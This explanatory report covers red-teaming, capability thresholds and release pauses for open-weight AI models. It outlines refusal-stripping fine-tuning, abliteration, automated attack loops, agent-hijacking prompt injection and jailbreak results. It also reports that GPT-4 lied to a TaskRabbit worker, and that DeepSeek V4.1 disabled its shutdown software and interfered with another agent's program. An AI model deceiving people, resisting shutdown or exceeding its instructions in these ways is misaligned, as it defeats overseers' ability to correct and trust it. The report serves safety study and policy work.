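# Red-teaming, capability thresholds and pauses before the open release of powerful AI models

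## Why publishing a model's weights changes what must be tested first

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, known as weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published such models, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.AI now publish many of the strongest. A developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded, so it has to investigate the model's dangers before release. Developers have built up practices for this since 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages. They attack their own models, measure what the models could do if misused, decide in advance which results would be too dangerous, and sometimes delay or cancel a release.

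### Weights, and who holds them

A large language model turns text into numbers, multiplies them by billions of other numbers (the weights) and turns the result into a prediction of the next fragment of text. Training is the slow, expensive process of adjusting the weights until the predictions are good. The weights hold everything the model has learned, from French grammar to ways of exploiting a flaw in a web browser. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) treat access to the weights as what matters most for governance, because whoever has them can repurpose the model without repeating the training. They also explain that "open-source" is usually the wrong word, because most releases described this way leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can change the model but could not rebuild it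 from scratch.

A closed model stays on its developer's machines. Customers type into a website, or write software that sends requests through an API (a channel by which one program calls another), and receive text back. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper in CBS News's *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, saying that some companies control every interaction with the helper while others let people take it home and do as they like with it.

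### What the developer gives up

A safeguard is anything that keeps a model from giving harmful help. Some safeguards are part of the weights, so they remain in a published model. The main one is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to reliably decline harmful requests. But refusals are stored in the weights, and further training can overwrite them. Researchers have designed methods specifically to resist such tampering. According to *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to undo these methods. Another technique, abliteration, edits a model so that it stops refusing requests of any kind. CBS News reports that a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, returns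 more than 8,000 models. This count doesn't measure harm, but it shows that ordinary users don't need to do the editing themselves.

Refusals can also weaken by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, cites evidence that fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) on harmless, commonly used data can have this effect.

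Other safeguards are separate programs on the developer's servers. An input filter checks the request before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the answer before it reaches the customer. Someone who downloads the weights gets neither filter, or gets copies they can switch off. The developer also can't monitor how they use the model or ban their account. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used its closed model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts, then used what it had found to strengthen its safeguards. If those people had run a downloaded model on their own hardware, its developer would have had no accounts to ban and probably wouldn't have known what they were doing.

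When the developer of a closed model fixes a fault, the fix reaches every user. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but it reaches only those who choose to install it, and the faulty version still works. Recalling an open model is even less effective. The most that AISI can suggest is halting downloads, which slows the spread, and releasing a safer replacement so that people lose interest in the old model. Licence terms do not solve the problem either. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models although the licence forbade it.

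In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI describes these losses as permanent. A company can release a closed model's weights later, but it cannot recall them once they are public. A mistaken delay therefore loses some months of benefit, while a mistaken release leaves a lasting hazard. When the evidence is unclear, there is value in waiting, at least if waiting produces better evidence.

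The safeguards on closed models can also be bypassed. Customers have used providers' own fine-tuning services to override refusals, as Tse and colleagues concede, and providers see little of what people do with the answers. Unlike a developer that has published its weights, a provider that discovers such a weakness can still do something about it.

### Testing what others could make

The developer of a hosted service can test the product roughly as customers will use it, with its filters and instructions in place. Tse and colleagues argue that the developer of an open-weight model has to consider the whole range of models and systems that others could build from it. People will fine-tune the model, cut parts out of it, compress it, merge it with other models, or train a second model on its answers. Others will connect it to tools that the developer never tried. Testing therefore needs to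 estimate the most dangerous ability that a capable stranger could draw out of the weights, and the released version's polite behaviour is a poor guide to that.

Ordinary testing, which consists of sending prompts and reading answers, can show that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one. A model that fails to write a working exploit may be unable to, or it may have been limited by a refusal, a clumsy prompt or too little training on the task, any of which an attacker with the weights can fix. Prompting alone therefore gives only a lower bound on the worst case. For a better estimate, testers need the weights and need to do what an attacker would, including malicious fine-tuning, which is further training to strip out refusals and raise harmful ability. AISI counts audits with full access as one of the two most valuable techniques available for open-weight models, along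 with filtering dangerous material out of the training data so that attackers have less to draw out.

DeepSeek has accepted part of this reasoning. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) reports that, under the policy DeepSeek published in December 2026, the company assesses the weights and the hosted service separately, and that every model it plans to publish is tested without the service's guardrails.

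Testers may need to plan for unskilled attackers as well as skilled ones, because one professional team can strip an open model's safeguards and republish the result for anyone to download. Tse and colleagues include this route in their framework, and it is the best objection to their own inference that risk at the frontier (the highest level of capability that any existing model has reached) lies mostly with well-resourced actors, since running and retraining the largest models takes serious hardware and skill. Cost also looks like a weak barrier. AISI put the price of one run of its long simulated cyberattacks at about $85 on Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 on DeepSeek's open V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised rates (which may not reflect what it costs to run the model privately). Ding and Anderson write in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export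 ban* that hackers like open models because they can run them locally and change their settings. They also report a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than a closed one. Z.AI is known for publishing weights, so this conclusion goes against its commercial interest, which is some reason to take it seriously.

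### The terms, and an invented decision

*Red-teaming* means trying to make a model behave harmfully to find its weaknesses before others do. A *capability evaluation* measures what a model can do at its best, including on tasks it would normally refuse. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or stop. The *capability buffer* is the margin between that threshold and the level at which the model would actually be dangerous. A *threshold-based pause* is a halt to training or release, triggered by a test result, that lasts until the developer has met stated conditions.

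Suppose a company called Larch wants to publish a model that is good at programming, but worries that criminals will use it to break into computers. Before training ends, its safety team chooses a test of 100 attempts to penetrate a simulated office network. The team judges that a model that succeeded 50 times would be of real use to criminals, and sets the threshold at 30. It leaves this 20-point buffer because testers miss things and outsiders will keep improving the model after release.

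Red-teamers then test the finished model and find that it drops most of its refusals for anyone who claims to teach computer security. With its refusals intact, the model breaks in on 4 of 100 attempts. The evaluators next train the refusals away, give the model better tools and run the test again. This effort to bring out a model's full ability is called *elicitation*. After elicitation, the model breaks in on 36 of 100 attempts.

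Larch might accept a score of 36 for a hosted service, where filters, monitoring and account bans would limit customers' access to the ability. It cannot accept that score for published weights, because 36 is above the threshold of 30, even though it is well short of 50. Larch pauses publication and says it will end the pause when a version scores below 30 on the same test with its refusals removed. It retrains the model on data without the attack material, gets a score of 22, and publishes the weights. If the team had chosen a buffer of 10 points, the threshold would have been 40 and Larch would have published the first version. If it had tested only the version with refusals intact, it would have seen a score of 4 and missed the problem.

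### What openness is good for

This effort is worthwhile only because open weights have value. Outsiders can check a developer's claims against the model itself. Some safety research, such as studying how a model produces an answer internally, needs direct access to the parameters, and AISI says that some of its own work depends on this access. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone. A business can build on an open model knowing that nobody can withdraw or quietly alter its copy. Speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt a model to their needs, and firms and countries that could never pay for the training get some say in a technology that a handful of companies would otherwise control. These gains have rarely been measured. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of open-weight models and had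 to reason from open-source software and open science.

Supporters of open weights argue that defenders need them, and an incident in July 2026 supports their case. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers during an internal test. Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with closed models, but the models' safeguards mistook the reverse engineering for an attack and blocked it, so the staff turned to open ones. *The Hugging Face Hack*, from ORF Middle East, argues that only a few hundred approved organisations can use the most cyber-capable American models, and that no such list can anticipate who will be attacked next. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, made a similar case that month in a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that openness seemed at least as likely to make safeguards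 harder to develop. Another critic, Papadatos, told The Next Web for *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

The Hugging Face episode shows that a closed model's safeguards can fail a defender when it most needs help, but this is one case, and the defender was a company with unusual expertise in open models. A slower or narrower release would also preserve many of the other benefits. Giving vetted researchers access first, for example, keeps much of the outside scrutiny, as Tse and colleagues note. Privacy is harder to preserve this way because it depends on having the weights.

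### How far behind the frontier

The danger a release adds depends on what people can already get elsewhere, so estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones come up in almost every release debate. The usual method is to take an open model's score and work out how much earlier a closed model first reached it.

Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models lag closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. By May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind as of 3 December 2026.

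These figures may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models*, a study by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Private tests may overstate it, because testers often use open models through outside hosts, which can serve degraded versions.

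Governments have examined cyberattacks more closely than any other area. AISI reported in July 2026 that two open Chinese models trailed the closed frontier in this area by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 narrow exercises, on which Z.AI's GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older. The 7-month figure comes from a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over, where GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse on that simulation than a closed model that was seven months older and had never been at the cyber frontier, so its true lag there was longer than 7 months. AISI also made no special effort to elicit the models' full abilities, which probably lowered the open models' scores a little.

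Later in July AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model averaged 17 steps on the same network, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. In October Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index. AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so this does not establish that the gap has widened since the summer. The gap may still widen, because Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot have begun deliberately reducing their models' offensive abilities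 before release.

An open model that matches a closed model from six months earlier can add risk without adding capability, because it offers the same ability without the closed model's filters and bans. A model that trails the frontier can also still do harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 turned public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

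## How red-teaming before release developed

Red-teaming began in the 1960s in American military simulations meant to anticipate Soviet threats, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024). The term spread to computer security, and AI developers borrowed it from there. For *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), researchers interviewed 28 people who attacked language models, at a time when professional red teams for these models barely existed. The practitioners in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) name the release of ChatGPT in 2022 as the turning point. Earlier that year, Anthropic had published a large study in which it paid people to attack a model, and DeepMind had published one that used a second model as the attacker.

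### Attacking a model by hand

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic paid 324 American crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks) to converse with an AI assistant and try to make it behave badly. The workers chose their own topics and did not know which model they were talking to. At each turn the assistant offered two replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances per turn to get a bad reply and gave Anthropic thousands of labelled pairs to train on. After about four turns the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Anthropic published the 38,961 attacks it collected.

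The models had 2.7 billion, 13 billion or 52 billion parameters. These are small by 2026 standards; Z.AI's GLM-5.3 has 320 billion. At each size, Anthropic compared four kinds of model that differed in how they were kept from giving harmful replies. Two kinds used a separate scoring model, trained on the workers' choices to predict how harmless a reply was.

| Kind of model | Safeguard | Attacks | Harmlessness score as size grew |
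|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None, only one example conversation to show the format | 5,152 | Flat |
| Prompted | 14 example conversations with a well-behaved assistant | 21,957 | Flat |
| Rejection sampling | The model drafts 16 replies and the scoring model discards the 14 most harmful | 3,981 | Flat, but high at every size |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | Training that rewards the model for replies the scoring model rates highly | 7,871 | Rose, so larger models were harder to attack |

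Only the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, and at 52 billion parameters they were as hard to attack as the models using rejection sampling. This mattered for open release, although Anthropic was not planning one, because RLHF changes the weights. A published copy therefore keeps the effect of RLHF, whereas rejection sampling needs the scoring model to run alongside.

The evidence for the improvement is weaker than it first looks. The harmlessness score came from the same scoring model that Anthropic had used to train the RLHF models, which partly explains their good scores, as Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge. The workers' ratings of their success showed no clear trend with model size. Rejection sampling also did well partly because its replies tended to be evasive, and a model that never answered would have done even better.

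In earlier tests with fixed lists of prompts, Anthropic had found that the 14 example conversations made a model much less toxic. But the prompted models resisted live attackers no better than the plain ones did. Live attackers, unlike a fixed list, can follow up on a half-successful attempt.

Judging whether an attack had succeeded also proved difficult. Anthropic had three reviewers each rate a sample of 1,000 attacks on the scale the original attackers had used. Agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.32, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. It rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure. Two companies could therefore run the same exercise on the same model and report quite different success rates.

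The 38,961 attacks did not cover all the ways to attack the models. About 50 workers produced some 80% of them, and because Anthropic paid by the task, some workers reused a template with one word changed. Nobody asked the models for malicious code, although the models had learned some programming. When workers asked for instructions for bombs or drugs, Anthropic could not be sure that the workers knew enough chemistry to judge the answer. Anthropic's own staff informally attacked the same models and found successful kinds of attack that do not appear in the published data.

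### Letting one model attack another

People are slow and expensive attackers. DeepMind had tried to automate the work seven months before Anthropic's study appeared. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, attacked a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, and used Gopher as the attacker too. The procedure is a loop:

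1. The attacking model writes a question.
2. The target chatbot replies.
3. A classifier (a smaller model that sorts text into categories) estimates the probability that the reply is offensive.
4. The researchers use the questions that worked to make the attacking model write more like them, and return to the first step.

In the first round, the attacker's only prompt was the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone. It wrote half a million questions, most of them ordinary small talk, and the classifier marked 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive.

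For later rounds DeepMind tried showing the attacker some successful questions as examples, fine-tuning it on them, and training it by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, if *x* is a question, *y* the chatbot's reply and *r(x, y)* the classifier's estimate that the reply is offensive, training pushes the attacker towards questions with a high average *r*. An attacker that pursued only this goal would find one question that worked and repeat it. The researchers therefore added a penalty for drifting away from the attacker's original behaviour, and minimised the sum

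α × (drift penalty) + (1 − α) × (reinforcement-learning loss),

where a larger α keeps the questions more varied. With α at 0.3, the chatbot gave offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had discovered that asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it worked well. With α at 0.4, the questions were about as difficult and as varied as questions that paid human attackers had written for an earlier dataset.

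The 3.7% and the 40% were measured on the same chatbot. A rate of harmful replies depends as much on the attacker as on the model, so it means little unless the developer also describes the attacks.

Automation was most useful for finding problems that people had not thought to look for. Perez and colleagues listed the 100 phrases most likely to make a reply offensive, and 37 of them did not appear in the human-written dataset. They traced one offensive joke to 546 copies in Gopher's training data, which a developer could delete before training the next model. When they changed the attacker's instruction to ask for phone numbers, 3,206 of 100,000 replies contained one, and some of the numbers belonged to real people. Offensive replies became more common as conversations went on.

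The classifier is the weak point. It can wrongly mark harmless replies, which people then waste time reading, or miss harmful ones, which the developer then never hears of. Perez and colleagues regard the second error as worse. In a later study, *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), no human participant could write a prompt that drew a reply with a toxicity score above 0.5, while the automated search found many. But the replies it counted included one from a version of Meta's Llama 2 that politely stated that cats cannot be friends with humans, which the classifier gave a toxicity probability of 0.9871.

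Automated red-teaming has since moved beyond chatbot insults. *GPT-Red* (2026) uses self-play, in which models improve by competing with one another, to red-team at scale. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, has built a system that searches for attacks suited to each model, and uses it on AI agents (models that can act through tools such as email). For *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tried to hijack agents by planting instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents they had to read. No publicly known attack hijacked GLM-5.2, but some attacks found by the automated search did. Against that search, GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models in the comparison, but fewer than the American closed models.

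### From offensive text to dangerous help

As models became more knowledgeable, developers began to worry more about answers that crowdworkers could not assess. Judging whether a recipe for a nerve agent would work, for example, takes a chemist, so developers had to find different testers. Definitions of red-teaming also widened. *STAR* (2024) adopts the definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which covers "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats" and so includes what a model can do as well as what it says.

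OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and in the same month began recruiting outside experts to attack it, eventually more than 50. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), their fields included chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, law and healthcare. OpenAI gave them early versions of the model, including one with very little safety training, and later versions as it added safeguards. It used their findings to retrain the model, and repeated the process several times.

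On weapons, the experts put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, an informal forerunner of later uplift trials. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. It was most likely to help people without scientific training. But many answers were too vague to use, long answers contained more mistakes, and the experts could not get the model to design a new biochemical substance. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 alone was not enough to let someone build such a weapon. On hacking, the experts found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at writing programs to exploit them.

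Most of these findings were written judgements, without a count of attempts or a success rate. This made them harder to compare between models than Anthropic's figures, but the experts who made them could tell a dangerous answer from one that was confident but wrong. The findings also depended on whom OpenAI invited. The company admitted that its experts were mostly highly educated people with ties to Western, English-speaking countries, and that its way of finding them probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

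The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested for a danger that did not involve a malicious user. It tried to find out whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers, acquire money and avoid being shut down. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. It then tested whether this system, on a rented server with a small budget, could earn more money and set up further copies. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating itself.

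The test is best known for an exchange in which GPT-4 asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it was a person with a vision impairment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses ARC's own account to correct the common retelling that the model devised the deception by itself. The model made up the excuse, but the researchers had supplied the TaskRabbit login and suggested hiring someone.

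OpenAI reported two large gaps in the testing behind ARC's negative result. ARC could not fine-tune the model, and it never had the released version, which could handle longer texts and solve some problems better. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to fill both gaps before anyone could judge the released model reliably, but it released GPT-4 before that happened. Because OpenAI hosted GPT-4, it could still have restricted access if a later test had gone badly.

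Before Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, more than 350 people attacked the model, including employees, contractors and staff from outside firms with expertise in cybersecurity, election fraud, law and civil rights. *Llama 2* (2023) reports how many successful prompts one person could write in an hour, on average. For the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, this number fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of attack and retraining. An attacker needed about 33 minutes to find a prompt that worked at the start and about two and a quarter hours at the end. On average, each new version also refused 90% of the prompts that had worked on the version before it.

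This is a good measure of progress because it accounts for attackers' effort and does not depend on a fixed list of prompts. It also implies that 1,000 people of similar skill, each spending an hour on the final 7-billion-parameter model, would still have found about 450 prompts that worked. Meta tried prompts in other languages but tested only answers in English. Like DeepMind, it found that long conversations produced more violations than single questions.

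Meta also tested whether the model could help someone make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. *Llama 2* reports only that the findings were "marginal and were mitigated". Readers cannot tell from this what the testers asked, how hard they tried or how Meta mitigated what they found. Alongside the chat version that the red team had attacked, Meta published the pretrained model and advised its users to be particularly careful. The pretrained model had no safety training, so the months of work to bring γ down had no effect on it. If Meta relied on refusal training to mitigate the weapons findings, anyone could avoid that training by using the pretrained model.

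Governments became involved in 2023. An American executive order made red-teaming widely known, and Britain and the United States set up institutes that could test models themselves. These institutes can get access that customers don't have. When CAISI, the American institute, tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it used versions with the companies' external filters switched off, so that blocked requests would not make the models look less capable than they were. AISI, the British institute, wrote that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had shown some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing.

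When an open-weight model is tested matters at least as much as the testers' access to it. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 while a bad result could still have changed Moonshot's plan to publish it. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, three weeks after Z.AI published the weights. By then anyone could download the model from Hugging Face, so CAISI did not need Z.AI's permission to test it, but a bad result could no longer have kept the model from anyone.

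### Outside tests of open-weight models in 2026

Three groups outside government have also published tests of Chinese open-weight models in 2026, each after the model was available to the public. Two of them tested their model through its developer's API, with the same access as any paying customer.

The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks, or the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, that the safety nonprofit SaferAI set it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test. Z.AI had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

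This seems to contradict CAISI, which found that the same model refused most malicious hacking requests. The results probably differ because the testers asked for different things. CAISI used 30 requests that stated a clearly harmful or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 usually declined them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks (ways of wording a request to get past refusals). But the model never refused when CAISI gave it 10 longer tasks that involved building working exploits and stated no openly malicious purpose. So GLM-5.2 refused mainly when a request stated harmful intent, which most attackers can leave out. A model that refused every exploit task would also turn away security staff who need to reproduce attacks, which is the complaint Hugging Face made about closed models in July. The two accounts disagree more on biology, because CAISI did record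 some refusals. It found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

FAR.AI, another nonprofit, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in May through DeepSeek's official API. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, asked for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with cyberattacks and with terrorism. The model refused every direct request, but complied with between 98% and 100% of requests in every subject when they used any of three simple attacks. The attacks took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours of work, and none required expertise in machine learning. While complying, the model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. The test does not establish that the model's instructions would work in practice.

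The quickest attack on DeepSeek V4 Pro was one that someone had already posted on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek V3.2, and it worked without a change. This is the clearest failure of red-teaming before release among the three cases, because DeepSeek could have found the attack by trying the published jailbreaks for V3.2 on V4 Pro. DeepSeek can now block it only on its own service.

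Closed models have similar weaknesses. According to The Next Web, FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In this comparison, Chinese and American developers therefore differ less in how well they train refusals than in what they can do once someone reports a flaw.

Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 tests on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 to find out whether agents built on the model would exceed their instructions, evade human oversight or manipulate people. The Straits Times article *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that Fangcun used the public API and received no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. The tests ran from 4 to 25 October, but DeepSeek did not release the model until 17 October, so the earliest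 tests may have been on the older versions that Fangcun used for comparison.

The new model did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including one about blackmail. But when it received a warning of imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of trials. When Fangcun explicitly instructed it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. In another test, it stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, although it had been told not to interfere.

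The fall from 39% to 2% is more encouraging for a company that writes careful instructions for its own product than for one that publishes weights, because people who download the weights write their own instructions and some will leave that instruction out. Fangcun also warned that the model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use. Anthropic's crowdworkers did not have this problem in 2022. It affects tests of what a model does unprompted more than tests of whether it will answer a forbidden question, because the answer itself is the evidence in those tests.

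Tests after release still warn the businesses that use a model and give its developer a list of faults to fix in the next one. Z.AI later moved some of its testing earlier. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August, two months after GLM-5.2, Z.AI announced it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of tests and stronger safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation and that Z.AI then published the weights. Two weeks is short compared with the six months OpenAI spent on safety work before it launched GPT-4, a much weaker model that it kept on its own servers.

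### What a refusal rate leaves out

Red-teaming can prove that a flaw exists, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that there are none, partly for statistical reasons. If testers draw 1,000 prompts at random from a large collection and the model handles all of them safely, they can be about 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than 0.3% of the prompts in that collection (the general rule is 3 divided by the number of trials). They have learned nothing about other kinds of prompts. Perez and colleagues cautioned in 2022 that a clean result is evidence of low risk only for the sort of questions that the attacker wrote. Real attackers keep changing a prompt until it works and then share it, instead of drawing prompts at random, so a failure rate of one in a million can be enough for them.

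A tester who had asked DeepSeek V4 Pro only direct questions, for example, would have recorded a perfect refusal rate, even though almost anyone could get around its refusals in an afternoon. OpenAI saw the danger of such results early. It wrote in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that it wanted clearer terms than "red-teaming", partly to avoid "false assurances".

More prompts and better attackers would narrow this gap for a hosted model. For an open-weight model, a second, larger gap would remain, because an attacker who can retrain the weights doesn't need a clever prompt. CAISI therefore calls its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 a lower bound. It had the weights on its own servers and could have removed the model's refusals, but it ran the tests with the refusals in place.

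Refusals can make it harder to measure how dangerous a model is. SaferAI could not finish its hacking test on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model kept declining. Those refusals are reassuring in a hosted service, but they do not show what the model could do. If Anthropic had been planning to publish the weights, it would have needed the score that SaferAI could not get. OpenAI faced this problem in 2025 with its open-weight gpt-oss models, which it tested after malicious fine-tuning. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists changes that OpenAI made in response to recommendations, including a check that the model had never refused during one of the biology tests.

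## Measuring dangerous capabilities

Developers estimate how dangerous a model would be without its refusals by running safer tests that resemble part of the danger, because having volunteers try to build a biological weapon with the model would be too dangerous. They then use the results to argue for a claim such as "this model does not reach the threshold".

### From a threat to a claim

The usual argument is that a model that fails at the tasks a harm requires cannot cause that harm, even if nobody tries to stop it. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) calls this an inability argument and notes that developers mainly relied on it at the time. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) applies the argument to hacking. To illustrate the steps, suppose that Larch, the invented company from earlier, is preparing its next model.

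1. Larch describes a threat scenario, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. It worries about small criminal gangs that want to hold companies to ransom but have no expert hackers.
2. It looks for the step that now stops most of these attackers. Its security staff believe that such gangs can often get into one computer but rarely manage to take over the whole network.
3. It builds a proxy task, a safe stand-in for that step. Here the task is to take over a simulated office network, starting from one computer.
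4. It elicits the model's full ability by removing refusals and supplying good tools.
5. It runs the task 30 times and counts the successes.
6. If the model fails, Larch infers that it would not get a gang past the difficult step, and so does not reach the threshold.

A mistake at any step undermines the conclusion. For example, if gangs actually fail because they can't collect the ransom, a model with very poor network skills could still help them. Under the template, developers must therefore look for the scenario that demands the least ability, because a model that fails at it is unlikely to succeed at harder ones.

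The first step is to describe the attacker, and developers often do this vaguely. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compared the safety policies of 12 developers. Magic, which builds coding models, described an attacker as skilled as a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker at all. Zhang found that, as of April 2026, major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly published nothing on the subject. The attacker's time and money determine whether a realistic test should allow five attempts per task or 100.

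The last step has the same weakness as red-teaming, because a model's failure proves less than its success. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian members of parliament in February 2026 that current tests "can show that an AI system is dangerous" but cannot show that it is safe. This is slightly too strong, since a model that fails by a wide margin on tasks far easier than a real attack is very unlikely to be dangerous. Inferring safety from failure becomes less reliable when models come close to succeeding, as the strongest open models now do.

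### What each kind of test can rule out

| Test | What the model does | What a poor result can help rule out | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | Answers exam questions | Help that needs knowledge the model lacks | Whether anyone could put the knowledge to use |
| Agent task | Completes one piece of work with software tools | Doing that piece of work unaided | Whether the model can link such pieces into an attack |
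| Simulated network | Attempts a whole attack on practice computers | Attacking similar networks unaided | Whether it would get past defenders who respond |
| Controlled trial | Assists one group of people while another works without it | Large gains for people like the participants | Whether other people would gain as much from it |

Knowledge tests are the cheapest to run, and for years developers could use them to argue that a model knew less than an expert and so could not replace one. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied the company's first open-weight model, shows that this argument no longer works. Reflection AI gave Beam and 12 other open models 100 questions about laboratory work with human pathogens. A model earned credit for a question only if it picked every correct statement and no wrong ones. On this test, a score of 31% beats the median expert.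 The weakest model scored 48.3% and Beam, the strongest, scored 61%. Developers therefore cannot use the test to rule out danger from any of the 13 models, although the scores do not prove that any of them is dangerous.

METR (2026), a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, draws the same conclusion about biology tests in general and argues that developers now need trials with people. Some developers already use both tests and trials. In 2025 Amazon used knowledge tests and independent uplift studies to judge whether its model Nova Premier was safe under the company's weapons threshold (*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, 2025). One test asked the model to correct mistakes planted in published laboratory procedures, which is closer to practical work than recalling a fact.

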